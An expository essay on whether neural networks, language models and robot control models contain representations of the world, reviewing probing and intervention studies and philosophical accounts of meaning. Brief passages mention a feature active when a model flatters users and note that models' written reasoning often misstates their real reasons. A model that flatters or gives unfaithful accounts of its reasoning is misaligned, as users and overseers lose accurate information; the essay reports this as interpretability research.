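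## Do trained neural networks contain pictures of the world?

Of the imaginary robots, the self-taught one is most like a present AI system. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. Engineers choose its size and layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the connections, changing them slightly after each error. A language model is trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text. Somebody designed the marks in Sellars's robot, but nobody decides what a language model's units will record. An engineer who examines the model finds long lists of numbers and has to discover what they match, if anything.

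The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is contested whether language models have an inner model of the world of the kind Tolman found in rats. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks models that only predict the next token lack one in principle. Good predictions alone cannot settle this. We need to know whether a network's inner states match something in structure, and whether the network uses the match. If the network was trained on text, we also need to know whether its states match the world or only what people write about it.

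### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each unit takes on a numerical value, its activation. The activations in one layer of a language model form a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a simple model that learns to calculate some quantity from this list, such as the latitude of a city named in the input. Researchers train the probe on some inputs and test it on others. They often score it by R², which is 1 if its answers are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations partway through a calculation and see whether the output changes accordingly. The engineer with the weather log used much the same two methods on the robot's tape.

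### A board game and a map

An early success with these methods involved the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any trapped opposing discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network never received a board or any rules, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, which showed that the network had not simply memorised games.

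A probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. Li and colleagues then altered the activations to change the probe's output for one disc. If the network used its internal representation of the board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

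The simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed to detect whether a disc was black or white in this network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they can detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the network's method of projection depends on whose turn it is.

So this network has a structural match and uses it. But it is hard to call the match a picture of the world, because a computer program generated the games and nobody placed any discs. The inner board matches the position that a list of moves produces under the rules of Othello. Since the list fully determines the position, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the network matches the text or what the text is about.

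In principle, geography allows that separation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of 39,585 places to Meta's pretrained Llama-2 language models. Simple probes recovered latitude and longitude from the largest model with an R² of 0.91, but the R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City. For the dates on which historical figures died, it was 0.84.

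Gurnee and Tegmark saw that some of the map's accuracy might come from the probe rather than the network. If the network recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country is and produce a decent map. They trained probes with one country left out, and the probes tended to put that country's places in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. In a small test of whether the model used this kind of information, they fixed the activation of a single unit that varied with dates and gave the model unfinished sentences such as "[title] by [author] was written in 19". Changing this value changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

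### The company that place names keep

A map recovered from a language model might still come from patterns among words. Places in the same region share a climate, a language and neighbours, so people use similar words when they write about them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much this explains by replacing Llama-2's activations with static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that summarise which other words the word tends to occur with. They involve no processing of the sentence the word appears in.

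Predicting coordinates from the average of the word vectors in each place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. A small Llama-2 model had an R² of about 0.9 for the same places, and its median error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz also found that the vectors of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors of western places were closer to those of American university names.

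Much of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the places in each country would score 0.96 or better. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, though more strongly than those from word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing that continent's average position.

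These results show that a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has gone beyond the text, since a table of word associations without a network passes much of the same test. They cannot show that language models have no model of the world, and Barenholtz does not claim this. Word vectors could hardly recover geography unless people wrote about places in ways that depend on where the places are.

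### Williams on text and world

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams had already worked out what stronger evidence would be. The paper begins with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually takes one speaker's place in the conversation. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

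Williams argues that a structural match alone cannot make up for the lack of contact. Even if a network's states for places have the same arrangement as the places, structural matches are too common, as Newman's argument showed, for this to make the states represent the places. The system has to exploit a match before it can give a state any content. An apparent match with the world could also be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. If the word statistics for colours have the same structure as the colours, a network that matches the statistics will match the colours too, even if only the statistics matter to its success. The robot's tape raised the same problem, since its marks matched both the thunder and the pulses in the microphone cable, which came between the robot and the thunder as text comes between a language model and the world.

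Williams and Shea both hold that a system exploits a match only if it is sensitive to the relations among its inner states and its success depends on the match. There is some evidence that language models have this sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that certain models get from a country's name to its capital's by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. When they took the list that led from Poland to Warsaw and added it while the model was processing "China", the model tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism.

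Success is harder to assess, because it depends on what the network is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams identifies the task by looking at what training reinforced, much as Millikan looks at what selection favoured. Training on next-token prediction reinforces probable text, whether or not it is true. Many models then get further training in which people rate their answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Williams argues that this training reinforces answers because of what they mean, and so makes truth part of the task.

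A model's task does not settle whether it relies on a match with the world or with the text. A model that only predicts text might still use an accurate map of the world to do so. For example, to continue a story in which a character is bad at geography, it might use the right capital to work out a plausible wrong answer. Williams therefore proposes an experiment. Researchers would find cases in which the world and the text differ, perhaps because writers mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. They would then adjust the model's activations to fit either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs most common in the text more closely. Whichever adjustment improves performance more shows which match the model relies on. Better performance means more probable text for a model trained only on prediction, and more accurate answers for one trained on ratings.

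An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came close to this. They pushed two models' activations for cities away from the correct coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the cities' countries. Williams points out that both models had been trained only to predict text, so true answers were the wrong measure of success. Chen and colleagues also did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the activations' match with word statistics. This omission is more serious because Barenholtz showed how much geography word statistics contain.

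A reviewer suggested to Williams that the octopus's problem might have a simpler solution. The model's states vary with the word "coconut", and the word varies with the presence of coconuts, so the states are indirectly connected with coconuts. Williams replies that this connection is very loose, because people constantly use words for things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. This reply is weaker against a structural account, because a map of cities can be accurate even if the people writing about each city are somewhere else.

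Williams's view of human ratings is more open to question. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer. Ratings therefore reinforce what raters believe, which is closer to the truth than raw word frequencies but still distinct from the facts it matches. Some training avoids this problem by rewarding a model when a program it has written passes a test. The case for a match with the facts is stronger here, because the result of running a program does not depend on anyone's opinion.

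### Keeping count of a line

When a network has to keep track of the text itself, the question of whether it represents the text or the world does not arise. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published online by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Many documents have a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. In one example, the model has used 42 characters of a 50-character line, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not.

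A probe recovered the character count from the network's activations with an R² of 0.985. The counts lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions of the activation space. Particular features of the network's activity respond to particular stretches of this curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them with the place cells in a rat's brain. Attention heads, which compare one token with earlier ones, rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width. They respond most strongly when the count is a little below the width, so their response depends on the relation between the two.

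Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. When the researchers erased it, the model's predictions became much worse where a new line was due and changed little elsewhere. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those typical of another count, they could change whether the model started a new line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, and compare these to visual illusions.

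This is probably the clearest example of a picture in a language model. The inner counts match the actual counts, the network uses relations among them, and its success depends on the match. The count also marks the model's own position in the line of text it is writing, like the robot's entry for its own position. Llama-2's map of the world's cities has no such marker, because the model has no position among the cities.

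### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without having an equally good inner model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned anything like the Newtonian mechanics used in the simulation. Ordinary probes cannot always tell, because many different quantities may be recoverable from the same activations. The researchers instead gave the network a little training on a new task and examined how it generalised. A network that already relied on masses, distances and velocities should easily learn a new quantity that depends on them.

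One new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. In one sample of solar systems, it found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, the program recovered the correct law.

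The network did badly even on simpler tasks that involved masses, relative positions and velocities. This weakens the defense that Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very well without knowing about gravitational force. The network seems to have learned many local rules instead of one general rule, as if Sellars's robot had a separate entry for the thunder's delay in each storm.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. They gave trained networks new yes-or-no tasks and checked how often a network gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The network most like Li's scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one, though training helped four other kinds of network. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that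 such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This is compatible with the finding that changing the inner board changes the predicted moves, because Li and colleagues tested the task they had trained their network on, while Vafa and colleagues tested new tasks. A network can use an inner board to predict legal moves even if that board is of little use for anything else. If a picture is of whatever the system's success depends on, these networks may picture the set of available moves better than they picture the discs.

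### Maps that the network does not use

Language models do not always use their inner maps, even for simple tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a small grid. They then gave language models a long list of words generated by moving at random between neighbouring squares. Earlier research had shown that the models' activations gradually take on the shape of the grid, so that words on neighbouring squares get similar activations. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this and then tested whether the models could use the grid.

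In one task, the model received several pairs of words, with the words in each pair two squares apart in the same direction, and had to complete a new pair. On a grid of sixteen squares, openly available models got about 40 per cent right, and they did worse on most other versions. The models had usually understood the rule, because some exceeded 75 per cent when the researchers stated each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues use the word "inert" for a representation like this map, which the models contained but made little use of. It resembles the robot's tape after the scanner breaks.

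Seven months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to get models to use the map. Before the test, they showed each model up to 32 worked examples of the same kind of task. Each example had its own list of wanderings and its own arrangement of fruit names on the grid, so the examples could not reveal the answer. Performance improved in all nine models they tested.

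Probes recovered the grid equally well with and without the worked examples, but the examples moved the map to a different part of the space of activations. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map and compared the damage with that from erasing a random part of the same size. Erasing the map did more harm after the worked examples than without them. The examples therefore made the rest of the network depend more on the map, without improving the map's structural match to the grid.

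A network can also use a representation for some tasks but not others. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes recovered spatial information from language models with an R² of at most 0.40, and intervening on that information shifted the models' answers. But different spatial tasks relied on largely different features. These models seem to have several partial maps that share little, whereas a rat uses much the same map to look for food and to run from danger.

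### Robots that reach for things

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to move a robot's arm. Like Sellars's robot, it has sensors and motors, so its inner states can match the objects in front of it without depending on what anyone has written about them.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes more than 775,000 interventions on three such models. In a typical one, the model processes the instruction "Pick up the apple" while looking at an apple and a banana. The researchers replace some of its activations with those from another run, in which the instruction was to pick up the banana and the two fruits had changed places. They measure how far the planned movement shifts toward the other object, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift). In one model with 36 layers, replacing the activations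 that reach the movement-producing part through a single layer gave a shift of more than 0.5. Replacing those from three neighbouring layers together gave a shift of nearly 0.7.

Changing the activations for the word "apple" early in the calculation changed which object the arm went for, while changing other activations later changed where it reached. This resembles the difference, on Sellars's tape, between the mark for a kind of thing and the numerals for its location. To check that the layers involved matter in practice, the researchers built a version of the model whose movements depended on only three of them. It succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original. A version that relied on a layer from outside this group succeeded in 17.8 per cent.

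These interventions show that the states help control the arm and that some of them carry information about where things are. They are weaker evidence about structure, because replacing a whole set of activations does not show whether the model uses relations among its states for different places, as the line-counting model uses the relation between a count and a width. An arm could reach the apple using a state that just corresponds to one direction of movement.

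Another study, *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found robots whose internal record of an instruction had little effect on what they did. The robots had learned to pick up one particular object in a scene, and were then told to pick up a different one that was also visible and within reach. In simulation, four models went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. On real robots, the model π0.5 went for the old object 80.8 per cent of the time and the requested one 10.8 per cent, and another model, GR00T, did even worse. Yet simple probes could accurately recover the requested object from the models' activations.

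Sellars insisted that symbols must mesh with habits of response, but these robots usually follow the habit instead of the symbols. It is as if Sellars's robot printed "I shall now turn down my microphone" and then drove to the barn because it always drives to the barn from there. The likely cause is training that repeatedly paired each scene with the same task, so that the scene alone predicted the right movement. Jiang and colleagues found that, after such training, activations grouped by scene more than by object. The instruction mattered much more where one scene served for several tasks, and replacing it there with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98 to 11.7 per cent.

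The same kind of model was easy to redirect in one study and hard in the other, probably because of differences in training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also found that some models are more sensitive than others to changes in wording. A robot with a camera and an arm can form a picture of its surroundings, but researchers still have to test each robot to find out which inner states guide its movements.

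### The tape and the network

The table compares present networks with Sellars's robot in sensing, action and correction.

| System | What causes its inner states | What they lead to | What corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellars's robot | Echoes and sounds | Movement | A storm without thunder |
| Othello network | Lists of moves | A predicted move | Errors in prediction, during training only |
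| Text-only language model | Text that people wrote | More text | Text and, for many models, human ratings, during training only |
| Language model working as an agent | Text, including the output of programs it runs | Changes to files, websites and programs | Training, and error messages during the task |
| Robot arm with a trained network | Camera images and instructions | Movement | Training, and new images during the task |

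The systems differ most obviously in how they sense things. If a fire destroys the barn tonight, the robot's next echo from that direction will be different, and so will its next entry. A text-only model's state for a famous building will stay the same after a fire until the model receives text about the fire. Places help cause the model's map of them, as Sellars required of the things a system pictures, but only through the people who write about them.

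Agents are harder to classify because much of what they deal with is text. A language model that repairs software has to work out how an unfamiliar program is organised, and it learns partly from what happens when it runs the code. If it is wrong about which file contains a function, its repair fails. The files are text, but they are also what the agent acts on. Bender and Koller's octopus never gets this kind of feedback, since it receives only another person's next message. So there is a better case that an agent pictures its surroundings than that a text-only model pictures cities, provided that interventions show the agent using its inner map.

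Sellars's robot can correct itself by cancelling a generalisation on its tape, but a trained network stores most of its generalisations in its connections, which correspond to the robot's wiring. Jiang and colleagues kept the connections fixed while they tested their robots, as engineers commonly do when they use a trained network. The robots could use new images to correct a movement in progress, but picking up the wrong object made a robot no less likely to do so again in the next trial.

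The text a language model writes for its own use may be the closest thing it has to the tape. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The model prints a sentence, reads it back, and prints another partly because of it, as Sellars's robot does. Lepori and colleagues found that the best models of this kind could sometimes use a newly learned grid, though not reliably. An agent can also keep notes from one step to the next. Suppose it writes that a command never deletes files, and the command then deletes one. The agent can cross out the note, and its later steps will follow the correction even though none of its connections has changed.

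## What is claimed in saying that a network's state means something?

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often publish lists of labels. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a list from Anthropic, whose researchers found features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that seem to correspond to Rwanda, sadness and the Golden Gate Bridge. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any inner state of a model that corresponds to a concept people can understand. A feature may be the activation of one unit or a pattern across thousands.

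A researcher who reports that "this feature represents lightning" could be making any of four claims:

1. The correlation claim: the feature is active when the input is about lightning, or when it contains the word.
2. The control claim: the feature causes outputs that are appropriate to lightning.
3. The structure claim: the feature belongs to a set of states whose relations match relations in the world, and the network uses the match.
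4. The role claim: the feature does in the network roughly what the word "lightning" does in our language.

The structure claim is about picturing, and the role claim is about signifying. The standard methods mostly test correlation and control.

### What each claim needs as evidence

Suppose a researcher runs a network on 100,000 passages, 500 of which are about lightning. One of the network's features is active in 450 of those and in 50 others. That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show whether the feature is active for the subject of lightning or for the word "lightning". To find out, she has to read the exceptions. If the feature is active for "lightning-fast delivery" but not for "a white flash split the sky over the harbour", it is active for the word.

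She also has to rule out chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual methods for explaining networks, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

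This can easily happen. Anthropic's researchers had 34 million candidate features. If each one switched on at random half the time, a given feature would have about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of correctly sorting twenty test passages into those about lightning and those about other things. About 32 of the 34 million would still get all twenty right. Real features are active much less often, but a researcher who searches millions of them needs a large test and an untrained network for comparison.

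To test the control claim, she has to change the feature and observe the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* predicts that strengthening or suppressing a feature will change the behaviour associated with its concept. If the model merely writes "lightning" more often, the feature may only promote a word. The evidence is better if the model also begins to tell swimmers to get out of the water.

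A single feature can't satisfy the structure claim, because the match is between relations. The network might, for example, have different states for lightning at different distances. The researcher would have to show that these states are in the same order as the distances, and that the network uses this order to predict when the thunder will arrive.

The role claim needs the kind of comparison a translator could make for "::", the robot's mark for lightning. The comparison covers what activates the feature, what the feature leads to inside the network and what the network finally does. Like the translation of "::", the claim can be more or less accurate.

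### One neuron and two Johns

A label can pass the tests for correlation and control and still be a bad translation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward writing "John" both when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel and when it has to name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

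A researcher might test this neuron only with questions about the Bible and find that it is active when the answer is "John" and inactive when the answer is "Luke" or "Peter". She might also find that switching it off makes the model less likely to answer "John". If she then labeled the neuron "John the apostle", after the traditional author of the Gospel, her evidence would support both the correlation claim and the control claim.

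The role claim fails, however. People who use the name for the apostle infer that he was a man who lived in the first century, not a computer program. The neuron adds the same word whether the subject is the apostle or the program, so other parts of the model must distinguish them. More questions about the Bible would never reveal that the role claim is false.

With Sellars's dot quotes, which classify words by their role, we can label the neuron more accurately. It promotes the word spelled "John", not a ·John·, which is a name with the role that "John" has when we talk about the apostle.

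An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the neuron's inputs would have labeled it differently from someone who looked at its outputs, and neither label would have been a translation.

Labels for whole beliefs can fail in a similar way. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. When the researchers adjusted that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

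The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the inference in both directions, from the tower to Rome and from Rome to the tower. The edit changed what followed from the tower's name, which is only part of the role of that belief, so it does not show that the researchers had found and changed the model's belief about where the tower is.

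### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers have proposed general conditions for an inner state to represent something, and Chalmers finds that most appeal to information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. It has the right use if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Conditions based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Conditions based on use work better for those concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine the two.

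The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria of this kind for language models. A state must carry information about a property, the model must use that information in a task, and the state must be able to misrepresent. The paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's verdicts apply to only one task at a time, which makes them less general and so less useful for explanation. It also drops the misrepresentation requirement.

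Harding's caution about tasks seems right for present networks. Some language models contain a map of the grid that they use after seeing worked examples but hardly use without them. Simply saying that such a model represents the grid would hide this difference. A researcher can still reach a general conclusion by testing many tasks.

The possibility of error also matters, at least to anyone who wants to make the role claim. The robot's entries for the lighthouse beam might be mistakes, or the beam might be part of what the mark means. A network's feature for lightning could raise the same question, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses this problem to distinguish the engineers' working notion of representation, which the paper considers useful, from the philosophical one, which requires a state to have a definite content. The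 paper recommends studying the parts of a network that respond to a state, as Nicholas Shea does. If those parts respond to the lightning feature by preparing for thunder, we have a reason to call the lighthouse cases mistakes.

*Use and usability* (2026) sorts several sciences' concepts of representation into levels and advises computer scientists to be precise about which one they mean. A report on the neuron for "John" that followed this advice would state that the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", and wouldn't mention the apostle.

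### From concepts to beliefs

Even a correct list of a system's active concepts would leave out much of what we want to know. Chalmers points out that if the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents. It might believe that an earthquake has happened, suppose for the sake of argument that one has, or be trying to cause one.

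Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", the automatic recording of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A log of a chess game might record the goal of winning, the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The tape of Sellars's robot looks like such a log. It has different kinds of entry for "thunder at the road" and "I shall now turn down my microphone", and the wiring treats them differently. Someone interpreting a neural network has to find out whether any difference inside the network separates kinds of attitude in this way.

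Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name belonged with which country. Together the probes could recover a complete statement, such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for kinds of statement that the researchers had chosen beforehand. A model's written reasoning is easier to read because it is already in sentences, but Chalmers warns that it often misstates the reasons for an answer and probably leaves many out.

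A label can also name a trait instead of a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. As Chalmers observes, a system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, just as a dog can be loyal without thinking about loyalty. The feature correlates with the model's own behaviour, so its label doesn't show that the model represents flattery.

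Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for finding a model's beliefs. They look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on subjects that the model should know about.
- Coherence: the marks fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
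- Use: the model relies on the marks in deciding what to write.

Each criterion comes in degrees. Accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they re-examined some apparently successful probes. Other researchers had trained these probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", without any negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found something that went along with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself.

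Coherence tests have a similar weakness. The sentences that most Westerners believe could also form a fairly consistent set, so a probe that picked out popular opinions might pass. To distinguish that probe from one that picks out truths, researchers need sentences that are popular but false. They can't check a probe's accuracy on disputed sentences, though those are often the ones people most want to settle.

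Some critics reject the whole search because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply, much as Williams does about maps, that tracking the truth might help a model predict text. Similarly, evolution favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, but true beliefs often helped them survive.

They acknowledge that a model that learned only from falsehoods could draw sensible conclusions from them and still fail the accuracy requirement. Judging the model by whether its beliefs are reasonable would be fairer, but much harder. Their criteria are therefore better suited to finding beliefs in a well-informed model than to deciding what a belief is.

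### Do a language model's words mean anything?

So far the labels have been for a model's inner states. People also ask whether the words a model writes have meaning. This question can have a different answer from the question about inner states, since the word "lightning" in a printed encyclopedia has a meaning although nothing inside the book understands it.

Bender and Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus tapping a telegraph cable to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the similar view that models learn patterns in how people write about the world, not patterns in the world, and that human readers supply the meaning. On this view, models lack reference, the connection between a word like "lightning" and flashes in the sky.

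Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer that meaning may not require reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises them as explaining a concept's meaning largely by its relations to other concepts. People learn concepts such as justice, prime numbers and quarks, which nobody has seen, mostly through their connections with other concepts. Text contains many such connections. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the sceptical argument works only for someone who already explains meaning through reference.

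Two sceptical replies concern the human side of the comparison. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, human concepts get their roles partly from sensation, movement and social norms, so a model that copies the relations among words captures those concepts only in part. Many defenders of conceptual roles think that two rules fix the meaning of "and": from A and B separately one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either part. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that they are right and that a model's inputs and outputs conform to the rules, but maintains that the model's "and" is still meaningless.

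That verdict is hard to accept on Sellars's account, where the role of "and" consists only of inferences. A model that reliably follows the rules for those inferences has the whole pattern, though Sellars would also ask whether anyone holds it to them. His account is less favourable to Piantadosi and Hill on "lightning", because that word's role includes saying it on seeing a flash and taking shelter afterwards, and a model trained only on text does neither. A model could therefore have nearly all of the role of "and", slightly less of the role of "prime number" and much less of the role of "lightning".

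Other philosophers look for meaning in the language rather than in the model. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. Models learn from that community's writings and may inherit its references. Jumbly Grindrod similarly argues that we should ask what gives words their meaning rather than what gives thoughts theirs. Words get their meaning from a language that already exists, so a model might use them meaningfully even if it had no thoughts.

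This is a plausible account of the model's words, but it doesn't support any label for the model's features. English speakers have a practice of using "lightning" for lightning but none of using a particular neuron's activation for anything, so someone who wants to translate the neuron still has to study what it does.

*Technohybridism* (2026) asks what happens to the community's language when the models' outputs become part of it. If models began to call thunder "lightning" and people copied them, the word would eventually apply to thunder, and what began as the models' mistake would be correct English. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is simplest when people set the standard and models follow it, and becomes more complicated when models also influence how people use words.

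Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Robert Brandom's view that meaning consists in inference to language models. They begin with Sellars's point that "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" is a good inference without the extra premise that all apples are fruit. Sellars called such inferences material, because they depend on what the words mean and not only on logical form. Programmers wrote logical rules into older AI systems, whereas a language model learns the step from "apple" to "fruit" through examples of its use. Arai and Tsugawa think this makes inference a better basis for explaining language models than reference or truth.

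They also address an objection by Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If meaning consists in inference, then someone who infers danger from "brown cow" seems to have made danger part of what "brown cow" means, although neither "brown" nor "cow" contributes it. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection needs a sharp line between truths of meaning, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and facts about the world. Quine doubted that such a line exists, and a model's training text doesn't mark one. However, a child may learn "whales are big" and "whales are mammals" from the same picture book, and these could still be different kinds of truth. A network's failure to separate the two kinds doesn't show that they are the same.

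On Brandom's view, a speaker must also endorse claims and answer for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that models produce possible moves in the game of giving reasons, and that people decide whether those moves count. This describes a chat well, since the user decides whether to rely on an answer. It is less clear whether it describes several agents that check one another's work. But those agents, like the twenty robots, would have to treat objections as reasons and not just count votes.

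*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by studying models' inner states. Such studies would help most with the claims about structure and role, but they would not settle whether meaning needs reference or a community.

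### Which parts of the network are the symbols?

Sellars's engineers designed the printer, so they knew where one mark on the tape ended and the next began. An interpreter of a neural network has to decide what to count as a mark before she can translate it. Consider two neurons with activations a and b. A passage about lightning gives a = 4 and b = 4, while one about a camera's flash gives a = 4 and b = −4. She could label the first neuron "flash" and say that the second indicates weather when positive and a camera when negative. But she could also define two mixtures,

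u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2

Lightning then gives u = 4 and v = 0, and the camera's flash gives u = 0 and v = 4. She can label u "lightning" and v "camera flash". Converting between the neurons' values and the mixtures loses no information, because a = u + v and b = u − v. The network has a single symbol for lightning if the mixtures are the units, but something like the phrase "weather flash" if the neurons are.

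For several years, many researchers preferred to interpret combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns.

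To separate the patterns, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original list from it. According to Chalmers, the autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, though Claude did the interpreting. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own entry, and a larger autoencoder might have found more. So the number of symbols researchers find depends partly on the autoencoder.

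In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so the second neuron in the example above would count as two symbols with one job each. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

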